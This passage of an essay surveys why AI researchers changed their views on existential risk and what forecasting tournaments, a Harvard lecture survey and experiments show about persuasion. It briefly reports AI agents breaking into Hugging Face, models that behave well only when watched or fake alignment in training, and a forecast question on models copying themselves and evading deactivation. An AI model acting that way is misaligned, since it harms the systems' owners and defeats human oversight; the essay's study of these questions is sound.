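A year later he said in a podcast interview that it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". The speed of progress had surprised him. He had also never expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals flow in only one direction, because he thought a mind needed loops. This reason is partly mistaken, because a language model reads what it has already written before producing each new piece of text, which creates a loop through the text. His surprise at what the models could do did not depend on this detail.

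Hofstadter thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, and expected that if it didn't, it would make people insignificant. He gave no argument about a machine's goals. That same summer, The Decoder (2023) quoted him warning that it was "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities about the world. These views are consistent, since a system may be unreliable now and still improve alarmingly fast.

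### Ng, LeCun and Turner

Andrew Ng looked for a reason to worry about AI and did not find one. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a June 2023 letter to his newsletter's readers, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, who had just signed the statement on extinction, and felt an ethical responsibility to understand them. He promised to talk to people who were concerned and report back.

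Ng spoke to Hinton within days. The two agreed that AI models understand the world, and that researchers should try to reach a consensus on risk as climate scientists had. By the end of the year Ng had concluded that the arguments for extinction were vague and amounted to saying that it could happen. As an experiment, he also gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause most of them. However he worded the request, the model responded with gentler measures, such as a publicity campaign.

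The test is decent evidence against the fear that an AI will cause harm by taking instructions too literally. It is less informative about agents that work unsupervised for hours, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Ng's complaint about vagueness is fair if the question is whether extinction is likely, but the argument may not require one specific route to disaster, as Mowshowitz told Cowen.

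LeCun saw the same progress as Hinton and Bengio but did not become more worried. He did not consider language models a route to human-level AI, so he learned little from their success about when it would arrive. Yet in October 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", which overlaps with Bengio's range, so timing can't be their main disagreement. LeCun expects engineers to make human-level AI controllable when they build it, and he saw no reason in ChatGPT to think otherwise.

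Public moves towards less worry seem rarer. The clearest example is Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking had supplied the concerned side with some of its mathematics. In a 2024 essay, "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong", he rejected the counting argument, which holds that training will probably produce an AI that fakes good behavior, because far more possible goals would lead an AI to fake it during training than to behave well sincerely.

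Critics point out that this argument would also predict that neural networks never learn anything useful. Suppose a network has seen the answers to 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^100 ways to answer the rest, and only one is entirely correct, yet trained networks often get most such answers right. Training favors some solutions over others, so we can't learn much about which one it will find by counting the possibilities. Thorstad makes a similar objection to Turner's theorems, and Turner has warned against treating them as evidence about trained systems.

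Turner lowered his confidence in particular arguments, which is easier to check than a change in someone's overall estimate. He did not give a new p(doom), and he said he was not arguing that alignment is easy.

### Hinton and Bengio in late 2026

Hinton's public estimate has hardly changed. In July 2025 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He usually gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. In 2024 he said that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it because people he respected thought the risk was smaller.

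In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said Hinton's 10% estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is a reason to act on a 10% risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 10%. Huang also exaggerated. Hinton did predict in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within about five years, and hospitals still employ them. But in 2015 he expected human-level AI much later than most forecasters do now, so he has predicted some advances too early and others too late.

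Hinton's main ground for hope is the exception he mentioned in 2015. At a conference in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He repeated the idea in October 2026, saying that humanity would be "toast" unless AI cared about people. A machine that could rewrite its own program might still keep such an instinct, because a mother who loves her child does not want to stop loving the child. Instrumental convergence would then help people, since an agent has reason to preserve its goals, whether good or bad.

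However, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* notes that researchers have no reliable way to give a superintelligent system this commitment. Even if they found one, people would be like children who never grow up, which might be an existential catastrophe under Carlsmith's definition.

According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, Hinton also expects AI to cause an accident comparable to Chernobyl in 2026 or 2027, such as a huge power cut or a week-long paralysis of the financial system. He thinks society would recover and finally pay attention.

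Bengio has become both more hopeful and more worried. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year. Three years earlier he had felt desperate because he had no idea how to fix the problem. His research on Scientist AI had since made him very confident that people can build systems without hidden goals.

But in a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said he now expected things to go wrong sooner, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face. His nonprofit, LawZero, has switched to goals it can reach earlier.

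Greater confidence that a method will work can be offset by less confidence that it will be ready in time. Suppose Bengio once gave his method a 40% chance of working, and an 80% chance of being ready in time if it worked. If he now puts those figures at 80% and 40%, the chance that it prevents a disaster is still 32%.

Bengio compares today's AI to drivers who are rewarded for arriving quickly and slow down only near speed detectors. He wants to build a system more like a driver who believes God is always watching. The comparison explains why a system might behave well only during tests, but not how to build one that always does. Bengio's confidence also rests on his own research, for which Canada and Germany promised LawZero CAN$300 million in September (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). His own account of motivated reasoning implies that an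 independent test of the method would be better evidence than his optimism.

He told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable, so neither his new hope nor his shorter deadline changes his view that companies should slow down.

### What moved them

By their own accounts, Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter changed their minds because they were surprised by what AI could do. Yudkowsky and Russell changed theirs by thinking through the question of goals, before AI could do much that was surprising. None of them says he changed his mind because an opponent beat him in a debate. Bengio comes closest to having been persuaded by someone else, since he got the argument from Russell's book, but it took ChatGPT to make him act on it.

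Surprising capabilities are good evidence for premise 1 and for an early date, but they make a person more worried only if he already thinks superhuman AI would be dangerous. If someone thinks such AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and his estimate of the chance that it arrives within 20 years rises from 10% to 90%, his estimate of the risk in that period rises from 1% to 9%. If he thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, as LeCun's asteroid comparison suggests, the risk remains negligible. Hinton had believed in 2015 that people would struggle to control such machines, and Bengio knew Russell's argument, so both had reason to be alarmed when they came to expect such AI sooner.

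The scientists known to have changed their minds may also be a misleading sample. Ng's letter cites the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who says that a "large, quiet majority" of AI researchers build useful software and do not share the fear. A pioneer who regrets his life's work makes a better news story than one who has stopped worrying. Suppose 50 researchers become more worried and 50 become less worried. If journalists report 40 of the first group and five of the second, the field will appear to be moving towards alarm by eight to one, even though equal numbers moved each way.

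The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award offer a small check on this, because the judges chose them for their work on deep learning, not their views on risk. Two of them, Hinton and Bengio, became much more worried, and none became less worried. But three people are a very small sample, and Hinton and Bengio did not change their minds independently. They reacted to the same models within months of each other, and Bengio cites Hinton's reasoning in explaining his own.

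AI Impacts invites researchers to take its surveys whether or not they are famous, which makes the surveys a better check. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the researchers' forecast dates moved much earlier, but their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%.

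## Whether debate changes minds: votes, surveys and experiments

Accounts by a few famous scientists of why they changed their minds are weak evidence of how debate affects other people. A debate can change the minds of its audience or its participants, or it can clarify what the participants disagree about without changing anyone's mind.

To show that a debate changed its audience's minds, researchers need every listener's opinion before and after, and a similar group that heard something else for comparison. For the debate's participants, researchers also have to ask why they changed their views, because news in the meantime may have been the cause. A disagreement has become clearer if each side can state the other's argument accurately, or if both can name in advance an event that would change their estimates of the risk.

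### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on particular risks, and the others were superforecasters. The organizers rewarded them for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

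Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither AI experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory requires, because another careful person's estimate is itself evidence. They suggest that people instead look for confirmation of what they already think when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

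That pattern could also arise if these participants expect the danger to appear suddenly and late, as Yudkowsky does. They would then make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. But that expectation doesn't as easily explain why they overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Scott Alexander, a critic of the tournament, suspected that views hadn't moved because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. He also thought a couple of months was probably too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion in his team had dwindled.

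### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

If the critics were right, better-chosen participants with more time should have come closer to agreeing. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

The skeptical group included nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

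The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
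|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even the small drop in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the skeptics. Six members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4's release. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as one, and a fifth gave no reason. The sixth cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which they could have learned from the discussion.

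The takeover case arose because the project defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Bostrom does. It counted only extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion for a million years. Permanent AI rule over a billion people in a rich economy would not qualify. However, the definition doesn't explain the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%.

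Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents wrote themselves. Skeptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group said that many would have to go right for it to survive.

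A person's estimate of the risk depends heavily on which outcome they treat as the one that needs explaining. With five steps that each have an 80% chance, the risk is 33% if catastrophe requires all of them, but 67% if survival does.

Summarizing an argument is a modest test of understanding it. Bengio could have summarized Russell's argument in 2019, years before it changed what he did. But Karger doubts that more time would have helped. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), he says there is no evidence that the participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours, though nobody has tried it, so there is no evidence against it either.

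### What a crux is worth

The project's main task was to find cruxes that events would settle by 2030. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. Each person spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

For each question, a participant gave the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it was. These two numbers and the participant's present estimate determine the risk if the answer is no. For example, one concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael, put the risk at 22.9%. She gave one question a 31.5% chance of a yes, which would raise her estimate to 30.5%. Her estimate after a no must then be 19.4%, because:

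0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

The question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Here is how Yael compares with a skeptic called Blake:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
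| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would push them further apart, and a no would bring them closer together. To weigh the two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues combine Blake's and Yael's forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a 22.2% chance of a yes. The expected gap is then:

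0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The question should therefore close about one point of a gap of nearly 23, or roughly 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected remaining gap of 21.48 points, slightly less than these rounded figures give.) This was the best question they found for bringing the two groups together. Nora and Tom, in the earlier example, closed their whole gap with a single question because they agreed completely about what each answer would mean.

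Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast is used. With Yael's 31.5% instead of the combined forecast, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, and with Blake's 15% it falls to 20.9. Neither expects their own estimate to rise or fall on average, since anyone who did should change it now. But Blake expects events to reassure Yael, while Yael expects almost no change in either of them.

The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and one-hour versions. The median skeptic gave a yes a 1% chance, but a yes would have raised that skeptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which makes the 1% chance of a yes look low. Breaking into a company's servers is less than the question requires, and the question remains open until the end of 2030.

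Other questions mattered mainly to one group. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed that a theoretical solution should work, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change. The skeptics cared more about whether anyone would develop a technology capable of killing everybody, and about seeing AI systems seek power.

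Each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. The skeptics would ignore the answer to the second question. A yes would narrow the gap between the groups by reassuring the concerned group, but both groups thought a no more likely, and a no would make the concerned group more worried. On the combined forecast, this question is therefore expected to widen the gap more than any other on the list.

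Deferring to peers can be reasonable, because if people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. But it makes persuasion harder, since an outsider with a good argument may have to convince the whole group before any one member changes their mind much.

Several popular topics had no informational value for the median person in either group, including faster economic growth in the United States and a law requiring companies to test AI before releasing it. The same was true of four published demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI models, although premise 4 depends on that idea. Some participants thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce to be informative, so the result probably reflects the wording of the question more than participants' views of the premise.

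These rankings come from 22 people and are mostly unreliable. Participants also considered only one event at a time. Several surprises in the same direction might close more of the gap than any one of them, but nobody asked participants about that possibility.

### Different centuries and different starting points

The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The two groups therefore agreed on a question that many public debates are about, and most of these skeptics were not disputing premise 1.

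The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed far more about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. But their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the skeptics seeing a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the concerned group 40%. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, concluded that the skeptics mostly expect things to take longer to go wrong.

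That is part of the explanation, but the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. Including these may account for some of the near-agreement, although answers to the question about 60% of humanity dying suggest that it matters less than the longer period.

Many of the skeptics still considered themselves concerned about AI. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. The median skeptic has less reason to act under Jones's baseline model, because their estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is half the ten-year risk at which the model's recommended spending on safety falls to zero.

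The forecasts reflected different views of how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, whereas the skeptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first.

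Both starting points come from history, and neither group could show that its comparison was the right one. Alexander raised this same problem against Cowen, and it remained unsolved after 80 hours of work.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks whether personality contributes to the disagreement. The skeptics met more of their deadlines and spent longer on each question, so they may be more conscientious, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The institute leaves the question to future research. Such differences would explain why people disagree but wouldn't show who is right.

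Scholars in other fields report more changes of belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of 29 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theories, but many learned under what conditions each side's theory holds. Those scholars could test their disagreement by running a study together, but nobody can yet observe whether AI causes a catastrophe in 2100.

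### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts.

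According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

The superforecasters had a worse record on AI than the experts did. This weakens one reason for preferring their low estimates of AI risk, since people trusted them because of their record. It also counts against assuming that AI will change as slowly as most other things do.

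The results are less relevant to the rest of the disagreement. The skeptics in the 2023 project already expected very powerful AI this century. They disagreed with the concerned group about whether it would acquire dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone, and whether society would react in time, and a mathematics score doesn't test any of these. The experts also underestimated AI progress, so their record gives little reason to trust their long-range forecasts.

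### A lecture at Harvard

Audiences may be easier to persuade than forecasters with a position to defend. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in discussion with Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer there who raised objections, and then took audience questions for another 13.

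*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, reports two surveys of the event's audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down.

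| How much they already knew about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, although all the groups began with similar estimates. This is consistent with the arguments themselves having an effect, since an argument shouldn't move people who have already taken it into account. If people had only wanted to please the speaker, those who knew a great deal would probably have moved up more than they did. The drop among experts comes from two people and may mean nothing. Soares and Kestin suggest that experts may have been struck by Kestin's objection that language models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values.

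The survey has serious weaknesses, some of which its two authors acknowledge. They were the event's speaker and moderator. Attendees had chosen an event with an alarming title, and 93% of those surveyed already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In 2024, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. Half of the audience did not complete both surveys, and anyone who left early in irritation would be missing from the results.

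There was also no control group, so nobody knows how much people's answers would have changed after a lecture on something else. Respondents rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, when the talk could have affected how much they thought they had known. They answered immediately, so the survey didn't measure whether the change lasted.

Mean confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Soares and Kestin take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs rather than become confused. That may be right, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could also leave people more worried and more confident.

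The Munk Debate's audience moved slightly in the opposite direction, from 67% to 64% in favor of the resolution. One possible reason is that Soares faced a moderator, while Bengio and Tegmark faced two opponents who were trying to win. But the two results measure different things. A vote can miss a large change in opinion, because a listener whose estimate falls from 90% to 55% may vote the same way twice. It can also exaggerate a tiny change, because a listener who goes from 49% to 51% may switch sides. The organizers could have learned more by asking each audience member for a probability before and after the debate and matching the answers, as Soares and Kestin did.

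### Controlled experiments

Randomly assigning people to hear an argument provides the missing control group. Hoes and Gilardi did this with headlines about existential risk, which made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the Harvard survey, but a headline contains little argument and no opposing reply. Field's short passages, which did contain arguments, produced no clear change among people with training in machine learning. That fits the Harvard finding that newcomers are easier to persuade, though the studies used different questions.

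A better test would randomly assign people who hadn't sought out the subject to watch a two-sided debate, a one-sided talk or a lecture on something unrelated. Researchers would ask for their estimates before, immediately after and a month later. If estimates have a standard deviation of about 30 points, each group would need roughly 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point effect. Researchers could also ask viewers to summarize both sides' arguments, because a debate might teach people what the disagreement is about without changing their estimates.
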